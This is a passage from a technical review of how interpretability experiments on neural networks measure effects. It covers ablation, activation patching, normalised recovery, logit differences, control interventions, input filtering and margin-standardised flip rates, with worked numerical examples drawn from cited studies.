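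Ablation cannot lower an accuracy of 0%, and it lowers an accuracy of 99.5% only if it pushes answers across the decision boundary. Ablation still had detectable effects on log-probability in both tasks. Huang used half of the copying examples to select the five heads whose removal lowered the right word's log-probability most. On the other half, removing one of these heads lowered it by an average of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads matched the selected set.

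Log-probability detected the effect when accuracy was at its ceiling because it still had room to rise or fall. On the copying task, the right word was nearly always the top prediction, but its log-probability averaged −0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. A 1-nat drop in log-odds lowers the log-probability by 0.67 nats at 44% but by only 0.002 nats at 99.9%, where an experimenter using log-probability could have missed the effect too.

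The choice of measure also affected the conclusion about what the heads do. If Huang had used accuracy, removing the heads would have shown no effect on arithmetic, and they would have looked specific to copying. But their effect on log-probability was only 0.139 nats larger for copying than for arithmetic, so removing them must have lowered log-probability on arithmetic by about 0.27 nats. Random heads often showed a comparable difference between the tasks (p = 0.078), and in a larger run with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). Huang concluded that there is no robust evidence that the heads in GPT-2 small are specific to copying. The evidence was stronger in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, where the selected heads passed the specificity test.

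Log-probability may not compare the tasks fairly, though. When an intervention has a small effect, the change in log-probability is about 1 − p times the change in log-odds, where p is the probability of the right answer. This factor is about 0.56 at the typical probability on the copying task and almost 1 on arithmetic, where p was about 0.06%. The same change in log-odds would therefore have changed log-probability nearly twice as much on arithmetic, so Huang's comparison may understate how specific the heads are to copying. Comparing changes in log-odds would avoid this.

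The audit also found an error that no outcome measure can correct. One natural implementation of head ablation zeroes values after the layer has mixed its heads' outputs, so it removes an arbitrary part of the mixture. Its effects were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods had none of their five most important heads in common.

### Normalised recovery

Some pairs of prompts produce much larger differences in the model's output than others. To make results comparable, researchers often divide a patch's effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

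recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted),

where LD is the logit difference. A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a recovery of 1, or 100%, means it restored the clean run's value.

The formula fails when the two runs barely differ. Suppose a patch shifts the logit difference by 0.3 nats on each of ten pairs of prompts. The gap between runs is 3 nats on nine pairs, giving 10% recovery on each, and 0.2 nats on the tenth, giving 150%. The average recovery is 24%, and the tenth pair contributes more to it than the other nine together. Dividing the average shift by the average gap gives 11%. If the clean run had scored 0.2 nats below the corrupted one on the tenth pair, the same shift would have counted as a recovery of −150%.

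A pair of runs can have a small gap but large margins. For example, if the logit difference is 5 in the clean run and 4.8 in the corrupted run, both runs are far from the boundary, but the gap is only 0.2 nats. Excluding pairs with small gaps is therefore not a substitute for excluding inputs near the boundary, or vice versa.

The fraction that Makelov and colleagues used depends directly on the margin because they divided by the clean logit difference. A 1-nat shift removes 20% of a 5-nat difference but 200% of a 0.5-nat one, so inputs with small margins can dominate the average. This may help explain why a patch along another direction removed 111.5% of the logit difference on average, more than enough to reverse it, yet switched only 45.1% of answers to the other name.

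One remedy is to set a minimum gap between the unpatched runs and exclude cases that fall below it. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied where in the network Llama-3.3-70B starts to use its estimate of its conversation partner's expertise. They patched activations between dialogues that differed in one participant's expertise and measured the result with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. They excluded every case in which the probe's confidence differed by less than 0.05 between the two unpatched dialogues, which removed 20.1% of the cases.

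Because this rule depends only on the unpatched runs, the result of a patch can't influence whether its case is kept. But the average describes only the dialogues in which the probe distinguished between levels of expertise. Noise can also still distort the results for the cases that are kept, since a chance change of 0.02 is 40% of a 0.05 gap. The 0.05 cutoff has no direct equivalent in nats, because the probe's confidence is a probability.

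The problem is smaller when logit gaps are large. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how language models compare numbers, reports an average gap of 10 to 13 logits. It also warns that when almost no answers change, recovery measures only how far the logit difference moved. Reporting the raw shift in nats and the flip rate alongside recovery lets readers see when this is the case.

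#### Recovery above 100%

Researchers disagree about what a recovery above 100% means. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) treats it as a sign of an invalid patch. In StableLM-2 1.6B, average recovery was about 100% or higher at every layer, including the earliest, and reached 138% on one group of questions. The study excluded the model from its causal conclusions.

Such a uniform result is suspicious, but a valid patch can also recover more than 100% of the logit difference. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of 0, and on the clean prompt component A adds 4 nats while component B subtracts 1, for a total of 3. Restoring A alone gives 4 nats, a recovery of 133%. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same difficulty for circuits, and consider it unsolved. An experimenter who finds only half of the helpful components and leaves out all the harmful ones can appear to have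 recovered all of a behaviour.

### Objections to the logit difference

The logit difference can rise because a patch makes the right answer more likely or because it makes the wrong one less likely. This matters most in restoring experiments, where the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and a patch damages the model so badly that every token becomes equally likely. The logit difference rises to 0, a recovery of 50%, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the right answer has a probability of only 0.002%. Neither accuracy nor the right answer's probability would show a recovery here.

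The remedy is to check the two answers separately, as *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does by reporting each answer's log-probability alongside the normalised logit difference. In ablations, general damage to the model pulls logit differences towards zero. Complete damage would shrink the difference by 5 nats on an input with a margin of 5, but by only 0.5 on one with a margin of 0.5. Larger shifts at larger margins are therefore not good evidence that a component matters more for those inputs.

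*Beyond Patching* (2026) raises another concern, that logit differences can mislead when the two answers' combined probability varies widely between prompts. It therefore also reports the difference between the answers' probabilities, which always lies between −1 and 1. This difference stays small when the model is unlikely to give either answer. In the earlier example of a likely refusal, where "yes" led "no" by 1.4 nats, it is only 0.6 percentage points. Its limited range also stops a single prompt from dominating an average. However, like a single probability, it flattens far from the boundary, so it's useful alongside the logit difference but a poor replacement for it.

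#### When contributions don't add up

Measuring effects in nats is attractive because a transformer adds up its components' contributions, but the final logits are only approximately a sum of those contributions. The model normalises its activations before computing the logits, dividing them by their overall size. If an ablation makes the activations smaller, this division magnifies every remaining contribution.

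In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang and colleagues tested how well the effects of individual components add up in Llama-2 chat models that had been told not to say the right answer. They replaced components' outputs with those from another prompt, without letting the change affect later components. They compared the sum of the separate effects on the log-odds with the effect of replacing the components together. The sum was smaller than the combined effect, but it was close when they replaced only a few components, especially in the two larger models.

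The effects of ablations can be further from additive when the ablations affect later components. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that removing an attention head changes the input to the next block in the same layer, and so usually changes that block's output too. Khemais tested 39 ablations in small transformers trained on a memory task. The larger this interaction between the head and the next block was, the worse a simple additive model predicted the network's answers (rank correlation −0.83). A cutoff that separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations failed on the other 25, so there is no known level of interaction below which the additive model is reliable.

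Some models also self-repair, meaning that a normally inactive backup head may take over when an experimenter ablates another head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 2 nats to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.6, which understates the head's contribution. If the margin were 1 nat, the ablation would not flip the model's answer, so a flip count would miss the contribution altogether.

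#### Effects that may not carry over

A component's effect might also change when another component changes. Suppose patching a head raises the logit difference by 0.5 nats. A researcher who uses this number to explain the whole circuit assumes that the head would still add 0.5 nats if an earlier head had a different output. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that patching one head at a time generally can't test this. They measure the change directly with

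T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0),

where Y is the logit difference, *u* and *v* are replacement outputs for the earlier and later heads, and 0 stands for a head's clean output. If the later head has the same effect whether or not the earlier one has changed, *T* is zero. Ordinary patching doesn't provide Y(u, v) or Y(u, 0), because the later head responds when the earlier one changes. The experimenter has to hold the later head's output fixed, which takes two extra runs for each combination.

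Kadu and colleagues tried this on the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. In the median test, the typical size of *T* was 2.62% of the later head's typical effect, although the largest single value was 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also found small values for all eight sentence templates. The repeat's comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of the values for those heads were too close to rounding error.

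The effects mostly carried over in this circuit. But the experimenters fixed the later head's output, so the test doesn't cover the earlier head's effect on that output. Other circuits may also behave differently.

### Why a patch can flip an answer that no ablation flips

Researchers sometimes patch a component and find that the answer flips, then ablate the same component and find that the answer stays the same. Khemais proves that this can happen even in a model that only adds up contributions and has no self-repair.

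Suppose two components each contribute 0.5 nats towards answer B, so a model prefers B to answer A by 1 nat. On another prompt, each contributes 1 nat towards A. Patching in one component from that prompt shifts the logit difference by 1.5 nats and flips the answer to A. Ablating one component removes only its 0.5 nats, so the model still prefers B. Patching either component is therefore sufficient to change the answer, but neither component is necessary for the original one. Khemais shows that such examples exist for any number of components from two upwards.

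A patch's effect is the difference between the component's contributions on the two prompts, whereas an ablation's effect depends only on its contribution on the prompt under test. The size of one effect therefore doesn't limit the size of the other. A component that adds 3 nats on both prompts would have no effect when patched but would lower the outcome measure by 3 nats when ablated, much like the neurons that Yavuz zeroed.

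Whether patching and ablation differ in which answers they flip depends on the margin. If a patch shifts the logit difference by 1.5 nats towards the other answer and an ablation shifts it by 0.5, both flip an answer with a margin of 0.3 nats, only the patch flips one with a margin of 1, and neither flips one with a margin of 2. Depending on the inputs, an experimenter who counts flips could therefore describe the same component as necessary and sufficient, only sufficient, or irrelevant. The measured changes in logit difference would be 1.5 and 0.5 nats in all three cases.

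Khemais also found the disagreement in a trained network. Patching one component flipped 85% of answers, with a median recovery of 104%, but ablating it left 57% of answers correct. The search had found only one component that was sufficient by itself, so this result is a better example of patching and ablation measuring different things than of redundancy.

The two-component example doesn't produce a recovery above 100%, although Khemais attributes such recoveries to redundancy too. The logit difference is 2 nats towards A on the other prompt and 1 nat towards B on the prompt under test, so each patch recovers only 50% of the 3-nat gap. In a purely additive model, recovery can exceed 100% only if something else shifts the logit difference in the opposite direction, as component B did in the earlier example.

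## Choosing test inputs and control interventions

An outcome measure applies only to the inputs tested, and experimenters rarely test every input they have. They may drop questions the model gets wrong, or keep only those on which it is unsure or those that an earlier intervention flipped. Each filter changes the margin distribution, and therefore the flip rate, even when the intervention is the same.

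### How common filters change the flip rate

Suppose a model answers questions with two options. Its signed margins (right answer minus wrong answer) follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 nats and a standard deviation of 3, so it gets 75% of the questions right. A meaningless disturbance then shifts every margin by 0.5 nats, up or down with equal probability. The table shows how often this flips an answer in five test sets.

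| Inputs kept | Share of all inputs | Flip rate | What to report alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 5.3% | The margin distribution |
| Right answers | 75% | 3.7% | Accuracy before filtering, and the flip rate for wrong answers |
| Right answers with margins of at least 1 nat | 63% | 0% | The cutoff, and the size of the margin shifts |
| Margins below 1 nat | 21% | 25% | The flip rate on unselected inputs |
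| Right answers that an earlier push of 1 nat made wrong | 12% | 26% | The flip rate of a control on the same inputs |

Keeping only right answers usually lowers the flip rate, because wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. Researchers have a good reason for this filter. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), those who search for circuits by hand start with a behaviour the model performs well, so that the mechanism is reliably present. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the bias. The study concerns tests of whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer, but the formula holds for any intervention. If A is 1 when the answer changes and C is 1 when the original answer was right, then

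P(A = 1 | C = 1) − P(A = 1) = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

The covariance is negative when right answers flip less often than wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues found that 5.0% of right answers and 13.2% of wrong ones flipped in one compressed model. At those rates, a model that was right on 80% of the questions would have an overall flip rate of 6.6%, and keeping only right answers would lower it by 1.6 points.

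The bias can also go the other way. An intervention that pushes towards a particular wrong answer can't flip inputs where the model already gives that answer, so dropping those inputs raises the flip rate.

If the model samples its answers, the experimenter needs one run to select the questions and a separate run to measure the baseline. Suppose a model gets each question right 60% of the time, and the experimenter keeps only the questions it got right on a single run. On a second run with no intervention, about 40% of the answers would be wrong.

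Patching experiments often select inputs based on both the clean and the corrupted run. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes with parentheses, requires the clean run to predict the right token and the corrupted run to predict another. This puts the two runs on opposite sides of the decision boundary, but the corrupted run may be 0.1 nats from it or 10. A patch that adds 0.2 nats would restore the right answer in the first case but not the second.

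A minimum margin removes every flip caused by pushes smaller than the cutoff, so it can hide a small real effect. A cutoff in probability can also be less strict than it looks. With two options, a probability gap of 0.1 is a margin of only 0.2 nats. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this cutoff in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* to search for influential neurons in models that take speech as input. They selected neurons using only recordings that the model classified correctly with a gap of at least 0.1 in both orders of the options. They then measured the neurons' effects on recordings of other people without applying the cutoff, so the filter affected which neurons they tested but did not restrict the margins of the test recordings.

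Keeping only ambiguous inputs raises the flip rate, but it is appropriate when the question is about near-ties themselves. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses pairs of ordinary words between which the public version of a model is nearly undecided. It has a further-trained version choose a word from each pair, then fine-tunes a model on those choices. One control fine-tunes a model on the public version's choices for the same pairs, so ordinary training on near-ties can't explain a difference between the two fine-tuned models. Another control groups the pairs by how close they are to a tie and balances the control labels within each group.

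If a test set includes only inputs where the model's answer flipped, many of them will have only just crossed the decision boundary, so they are easy to flip back. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied cues, such as a suggested answer, that make a model abandon a right answer. Patching three attention heads with their activations from the prompt without the cue reversed 17 of 76 flips. Patching three random heads from the same range of layers reversed 10, so much of the apparent recovery did not depend on choosing those particular heads. With only 76 flips, the difference between 17 and 10 could plausibly be due to chance. The study also reports how many answers stay right when an intervention is applied to prompts without a cue, which shows whether the intervention itself causes errors.

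### The known-facts filter in causal tracing

A model can answer correctly without assigning the answer a high probability. In a well-known early patching study, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. They had the model complete sentences about facts and kept the texts in which it named the right object before any other capitalised word. They then cut each text off just before the object and sampled 1,000 of the resulting prompts. Because the model always chose its most probable token, the right token ranked first on every prompt, but its probability averaged only 27.0%.

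Answers with that average probability can have very different margins. A token with a probability of 27% leads by 0.3 nats if the runner-up is at 20%, but by 2.2 nats if the runner-up is at 3%. The filter therefore ensured that the model could name the facts, but its answers could still have been close to the boundary.

Meng and colleagues then added random noise to the subject's name, which cut the right answer's average probability to 8.47%. They restored internal states one at a time, and restoring the state at layer 15 for the subject's last token raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. Facts with very low probabilities counted less towards this average, since the same shift in log-odds changes a very low probability much less than a moderate one. With noise a third as strong, the noisy runs barely differed from the clean ones, and the effects of individual states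 were hard to see.

One low-confidence example also looked different from the rest. No group of layers stood out at the subject's name, and the model seemed to guess from the word "performing" that the person played the piano. A stricter filter would have removed such cases and might have made the average pattern look cleaner.

To compare GPT-2 XL with larger models, Meng and colleagues reused the GPT-2 XL prompts and, for each larger model, dropped those on which it predicted a different word. The larger models' test sets therefore contained only facts that GPT-2 XL also predicted correctly. These facts are probably easier than average, so the larger models may have had unusually large margins on them.

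### Running the control on the same inputs

Arbitrary disturbances also flip answers near the boundary, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found when they changed only the batch size. A control therefore has to use the same inputs as the real intervention.

Suppose an experimenter ablates a chosen attention head on near-ties and random heads on ordinary questions. If the density of margins near zero is ten times as high among the near-ties, the chosen head will seem about ten times as strong as the random ones, even if every ablation moves every margin the same small distance towards the boundary. Reweighting the inputs afterwards can correct some of these mismatches, but running the control on the same inputs avoids them.

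Even when an intervention and its control are tested on the same inputs, flip rates can understate the difference between them if all the inputs are near-ties. If every input has a margin of 0.1 nats, an ablation that pushes every margin 2 nats towards the boundary flips every answer, but random ablations that shift margins by only 0.2 nats, equally often in either direction, flip half. The sizes of the margin shifts show the tenfold difference, so they are worth reporting for the control as well.

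### What each control rules out

| Control | What it keeps equal | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat run without an intervention | Everything | Sampling or rounding flipped the answers |
| Random components or directions | The number of components, or the vector's length | Any choice of that size would have worked |
| Size-matched disturbance | The length of the change and where it enters the network | The network is fragile at that point |
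| Activity-matched components | How often and how strongly the components are active | Active components have large effects whatever they encode |
| Label-shuffled direction | The examples and the way of building the vector | The method finds effective vectors even without meaningful labels |
| Output-disruption-matched direction | The change in probabilities on unrelated prompts | The intervention disrupts the model more in general |

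Experimenters can combine these. Huang's audit of head ablations, for instance, used both random heads and other heads from the same layers.

#### Matching size and location

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested whether ablating one block of an image classifier reveals what that block computes. They replaced the block's output with its average over 256 images, which is equivalent to adding a vector Δ to the network's activations. For the control, they shuffled the entries of Δ and added the result at the same place. Shuffling preserves the vector's length but destroys its relation to what the block computed. They ran every ablation, with ten different shuffles, on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set.

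In the smallest MambaVision model, the most damaging ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and its shuffled version lowered it by 1.29. The damage mostly reflected how fragile the network was at that point, but without the control, an experimenter would have called this block the most important in the model. Across all 12 blocks, the shuffled versions did 0.016 points more damage on average, with a 90% interval from 0.044 more to 0.016 less. The real and shuffled ablations ran on the same images, so a difference in starting margins could not create or hide a difference between them.

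The control could detect a difference. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, the real ablation did significantly more damage than the shuffled one in five of 12 layers, by up to 4.2 points. Part of the contrast with MambaVision arises because ablating one block did less damage there, 0.34 points on average compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small. On a scale where 0 means shuffling reproduces all the damage and 1 means it reproduces none, MambaVision scored 0.20 and DeiT-Small 0.91, but Swin-T, another attention-only model, scored 0.24.

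The blocks' content can still be important even though each block has a small effect on its own. Removing all six of MambaVision's attention blocks together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points. Shuffled disturbances lowered it by only 7.8 points, even when Kousar and Zia shuffled neighbouring blocks in the same way so that the blocks' disturbances still reinforced each other.

A single random control can give a misleading estimate of an ablation's effect. For the first block of Swin-T, the real ablation appeared to do 1.65 points more damage than its control when only one shuffle was used. With ten shuffles, the estimated difference fell to 0.32 points.

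#### Matching activity

Zhao and colleagues had eight audio-language models judge whether a person describing a picture was cognitively healthy or impaired. For each group, they selected the 0.5% of neurons whose activation frequency most favoured that group, then set them to zero. They point out that with only two possible answers, any set of neurons that moves the boundary will look specific to one answer. They therefore compared each selected set with 20 random sets that matched its number of neurons in each layer.

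In the model Kimi-Audio, ablating one of the selected sets flipped 88% of the correct "healthy" answers, compared with 16% for random sets. That 16% is high enough to suggest that the model was nearly undecided about some recordings. But the difference also appears in the log-odds. The four strongest sets, including this one, shifted the log-odds by 1.6 to 2.6 nats on average, while random sets shifted them by at most 0.17. Zhao and colleagues counted a set as influential only if it differed from random sets in both probability and log-odds, and seven of 24 sets passed.

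Zeroing very active neurons might have large effects whatever those neurons encode. Zhao and colleagues therefore drew another 20 control sets for each of the eight strongest sets, matched layer by layer on how often and how strongly the neurons were active. Six of the eight still passed when compared with these controls.

None of these controls shows that the neurons encode the diagnosis. For the four strongest sets, adding one constant to every recording's log-odds would explain 61 to 91% of the mean squared change, and the models still ranked the recordings in much the same order, so the ablation had mostly moved the boundary. Steering along the average difference between the two groups also changed answers, but not significantly more than random vectors of the same length did.

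#### Matching disruption of the output

Two steering vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts, because networks are more sensitive in some directions than in others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore adjusted the strength of every vector until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by a KL divergence of about 0.1. In Qwen3-14B, a vector designed to reduce sycophancy shifted the logit difference between two answers by 4.23 nats. None of 320 random vectors shifted it as far, but on average they shifted it by 1.12 nats in the same direction, or 26.5% as much. One possible reason is that general disruption pulls logit differences towards zero, which would look like reduced sycophancy in a model that initially favoured the sycophantic answer.

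Luo and colleagues also built 320 vectors from the original examples after randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as sycophantic. Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector, so the comparison missed its preregistered threshold (p = 0.016, with 0.01 required). But shuffling had not removed the original direction. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and the four with larger effects were all above 0.80. A control can therefore be too similar to the intervention it is meant to test, and Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these similarities alongside the p-value.

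Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied random, label-shuffled and disruption-matched controls to 109 steering interventions in four models. Steering moved the probability of the target behaviour by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, while the averages for all three controls were close to zero. The controls differed more than these averages suggest. The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls in about 96% of cases for random vectors and 84% for disruption-matched ones, but only 72% for label-shuffled ones. This would be expected if many shuffled vectors point partly along the real one and many others partly against it, so that their effects are large but cancel out in the average. Raj also pooled interventions meant to strengthen a behaviour with ones meant to weaken it, so a general drift like the one in Qwen3-14B would partly cancel out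 of the averages.

Test inputs can also act as a control. Luo and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 64 questions, one where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. They tested two models and scored each in two ways. When the user was wrong, the vector improved the score in all four tests, but when the user was right, it lowered the score in three of them. In those three, the vector may simply have made the model disagree with the user. Testing only the versions where the user was wrong would not have revealed this.

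### Rejecting inputs that random interventions disturb

Experimenters can also use random interventions to screen out unstable inputs. In *Prune to Probe*, Qi and Jiang (2026) do this to decide when a reasoning model can stop writing. After the model has stated an answer, they briefly zero 256 internal values that had made it more likely to continue, and measure the stop margin, which is the stop token's logit minus the highest other logit. They repeat this with two random sets of values, matched by layer and number.

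If the stop token is not already ranked first on a maths problem, the reasoning ends only if the targeted set leaves the stop margin at least 6 nats higher than either random set does, and neither random set moves the margin by more than 0.75 nats. Suppose the stop margin starts at −8, rises to −1 under the targeted set, and becomes −7.8 and −7.5 under the random sets. The targeted margin is 6.5 nats above the higher random one and the largest random shift is 0.5 nats, so the reasoning ends. If the second random set had raised the margin to −7, the difference would still have been 6 nats, but the rule would have rejected the state as too sensitive. For multiple-choice questions, the limit on random shifts is 0.4375 nats.

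The method measures how stable an answer is, and a stable answer can be wrong. All 86 early stops on maths problems kept right answers, but 71 of the 190 on multiple-choice questions kept wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, the difference between targeted and random interventions distinguished right from wrong answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.502).

Such a rule could help choose test inputs for other experiments, since it measures sensitivity directly rather than inferring it from the margin. But two random draws are few, and the cutoffs may not suit another task. Experimenters who use the rule also need new random interventions for the control, because the original ones are guaranteed to look weak on inputs chosen for showing little effect from them.

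### Activations the model does not normally produce

Small margins can let a modest intervention flip many answers, but they don't make its margin shifts larger. To test whether small margins explain a high flip rate, an experimenter can sort the inputs by their margin before the intervention and compare the margin shifts with those of a matched control. If the flips are concentrated at low margins and the shifts are no larger than the control's, small margins are enough to explain the flip rate. If the shifts are large at every margin, they need a different explanation.

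The intervention may have put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. If the activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1, copying the first coordinate of the point (1, 0) into the point (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle, even though both coordinates came from natural activations. The paper also reports tests of three common kinds of intervention on real networks. In each case, the resulting activations differed from natural ones by more than two natural samples differed from each other.

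Unusual activations don't always invalidate a result. If the later layers don't use the unusual part, it can't affect the answer. But if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't, the model may give the answer the experimenter predicted through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. Testing only inputs on which the model is confident doesn't prevent this.

Researchers can check an intervention by measuring how far the altered activations lie from natural ones, using the distance between two natural samples as a baseline. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim being made, so a large distance is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an error.

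Repeating the experiment with activations from real inputs also helps. When Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output with the same block's output on another image, the ranking of the blocks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.96). This control is not size-matched, because two random samples differ by about √2 times as much as one sample differs from the average.

Controls can have the same problem. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled disturbance lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by only 1.4, possibly because shuffling moved large values into positions where values are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control on MambaVision that randomly reversed the signs of entries without moving them, and it led to the same overall conclusion. Averages from the wrong kind of input can also hide a real effect. When they tested larger images,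 the real ablations did 0.23 points more damage than their controls, but the difference disappeared when they reused averages from smaller images.

### Learned interventions that overshoot

Some methods learn which part of an activation to patch. The best known, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model give the other prompt's answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared patching along such directions with patching the whole activation at the same place. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching along a learned direction in the last state before the output shifted the log-odds three times as far as patching the whole state, although the direction is only part of that state.

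The explanation is that the rest of the state pushes back. For a small change Δ to the activation, the shift in the log-odds is approximately w·Δ, where w is the gradient of the log-odds. Splitting Δ into a part along the learned direction and a remainder at right angles to it gives

w·Δ = w·Δ_learned + w·Δ_rest.

If the whole patch shifts the log-odds by 2 nats and the learned direction shifts them by 6, the rest of the patch must contribute −4. One component can recover more than 100% of a logit difference for the same reason.

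The usual DAS objective, cross-entropy, rewards ever larger effects, so training favours directions that leave out whatever counteracts those effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by changing only the objective, to target the effect of replacing the whole input. Across fourteen models, the learned effect at the last state fell close to that target. The excess over the target therefore came mostly from the objective and was not evidence that the direction had isolated a concept more cleanly. At most places inside the network, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, including some places where the whole patch had no significant effect.

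The way to check for inflation is therefore to patch the whole activation at the same place on the same inputs, which involves no training. Measuring distance from natural activations doesn't replace this check, because a training objective can inflate an effect without making the activation very unusual. The comparison with this patch should also use margin shifts, since flips can hide the excess effect at small margins and exaggerate its importance at larger ones.

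## Adjusting results for margin

Even when an experiment has suitable inputs and controls, two tasks or two models can differ in how many inputs lie near the decision boundary. An experimenter can correct for this afterwards by comparing inputs with similar margins. This correction suits cases where the margins differ for reasons unrelated to the research question, because it also removes any effect that works by changing the starting margin.

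### Preparing the comparison

The experimenter first measures each input's margin without the intervention. If the model samples its answers, these runs should be separate from the baseline runs used to measure the effect.

The next step is to divide the margins into bins and fix the edges before seeing the intervention's results. Someone who moves the edges afterwards can often find a division that makes two groups look different, or alike. The bins also need to be narrow near the boundary. Suppose a bin covers margins from 0 to 2 nats, with task A's inputs around 0.3 and task B's around 1.7. A 1-nat push towards the boundary flips all of A's inputs and none of B's, although they share a bin.

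Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, used bins to study how 13 versions of open models respond when a user suggests a wrong answer. For each model, they ranked the questions it answered correctly by the right answer's lead over the wrong answer that the user would name. This lead matters more here than the top-two margin because the user may name an answer other than the runner-up. They then split the questions into five equal bins. This ensures that every bin has enough questions, but the same fifth can cover very different leads in different models. They therefore plotted each fifth at its median lead, on an axis shared by all the models, so that readers can compare models at equal leads.

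For every bin, the experimenter should report the number of inputs, the flip rate and, if logits are available, the average margin shift. In this study, when the user wrote "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong letter, a model's average shift varied by at most a factor of two or three across the fifths of its inputs, while the flip rate fell steeply as the lead grew. The models therefore flipped less on firmly held answers mainly because those answers had larger leads.

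Before combining the bins into one number, the experimenter should check that both groups have inputs in each of them.

### A worked reversal

Suppose an experimenter applies the same intervention to 1,000 inputs from each of two tasks and sorts them by margin.

| | Near | Middle | Far | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs in task A | 400 | 400 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Inputs in task B | 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,000 |
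| Flip rate in task A | 50% | 10% | 1% | 24.2% |
| Flip rate in task B | 50% | 10% | 1% | 8.6% |

The tasks have identical flip rates in every bin. Task A seems nearly three times as sensitive to the intervention only because it has more inputs near the decision boundary.

Suppose B's flip rate in the middle bin is 20% instead of 10%. B is now more sensitive than A in that bin and equally sensitive in the other two, but its crude flip rate rises only to 11.6%, still less than half of A's.

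Standardisation corrects this by applying the same mix of inputs to both tasks:

standardised flip rate = Σ_b w_b r_b,

where r_b is a task's flip rate in bin *b* and w_b is that bin's share of the chosen mix. Pooling the two tasks gives 500 near, 700 middle and 800 far inputs, or shares of 25%, 35% and 40%. The results are

- task A: 0.25 × 50% + 0.35 × 10% + 0.40 × 1% = 16.4%
- task B: 0.25 × 50% + 0.35 × 20% + 0.40 × 1% = 19.9%

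After adjustment, A's flip rate is lower than B's, which reverses the crude order. A's mix of inputs raised its crude rate by 16.1 points relative to B's, and its lower rate in the middle bin reduced it by 3.5, leaving A 12.6 points higher.

The size of the gap depends on the mix. With A's own mix, the rates are 24.2% for A and 28.2% for B, and with B's mix they are 8.6% and 11.6%. B's overall rate is higher with both mixes because its rate is at least as high as A's in every bin. If B's rate were higher in one bin and lower in another, the choice of mix could determine which task looked more sensitive. The experimenter should therefore report the mix and choose one that suits the question, such as the mix of margins in real users' prompts.

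Standardised rates can also be less certain than they look. If the pooled mix is treated as fixed, the variance of each rate is Σ_b w_b² r_b(1 − r_b)/n_b, where n_b is the number of inputs in the bin. The 3.5-point gap has a standard error of 1.7 points, so its 95% interval is about 0.1 to 6.9 points. Around half of the gap's variance comes from B's 100 near inputs, although the tasks don't differ in that bin. The 10-point difference in the middle bin is much clearer, with an interval of 4.6 to 15.4 points. This is a good reason to report the bins as well as the total.

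### Standardising, matching or regressing

Standardisation requires no assumption about how the flip rate changes from bin to bin, and the result applies to a population the experimenter can name. Its main weaknesses are that margins may still differ within a bin and that it fails if either group has an empty bin.

Matching pairs each input from one group with an input from the other that has nearly the same margin. Paired inputs can have closer margins than inputs that merely share a bin, and the experimenter can also match on other properties, such as prompt length. But matching discards every input without a partner. In the worked example, pairing inputs one to one within bins would leave at most 100 near, 300 middle and 200 far pairs, and discard at least 800 of the 2,000 inputs. The flip rates in the matched set would be 13.7% for A and 18.7% for B. These differ from the standardised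 rates because matching creates another mix of inputs that neither task started with.

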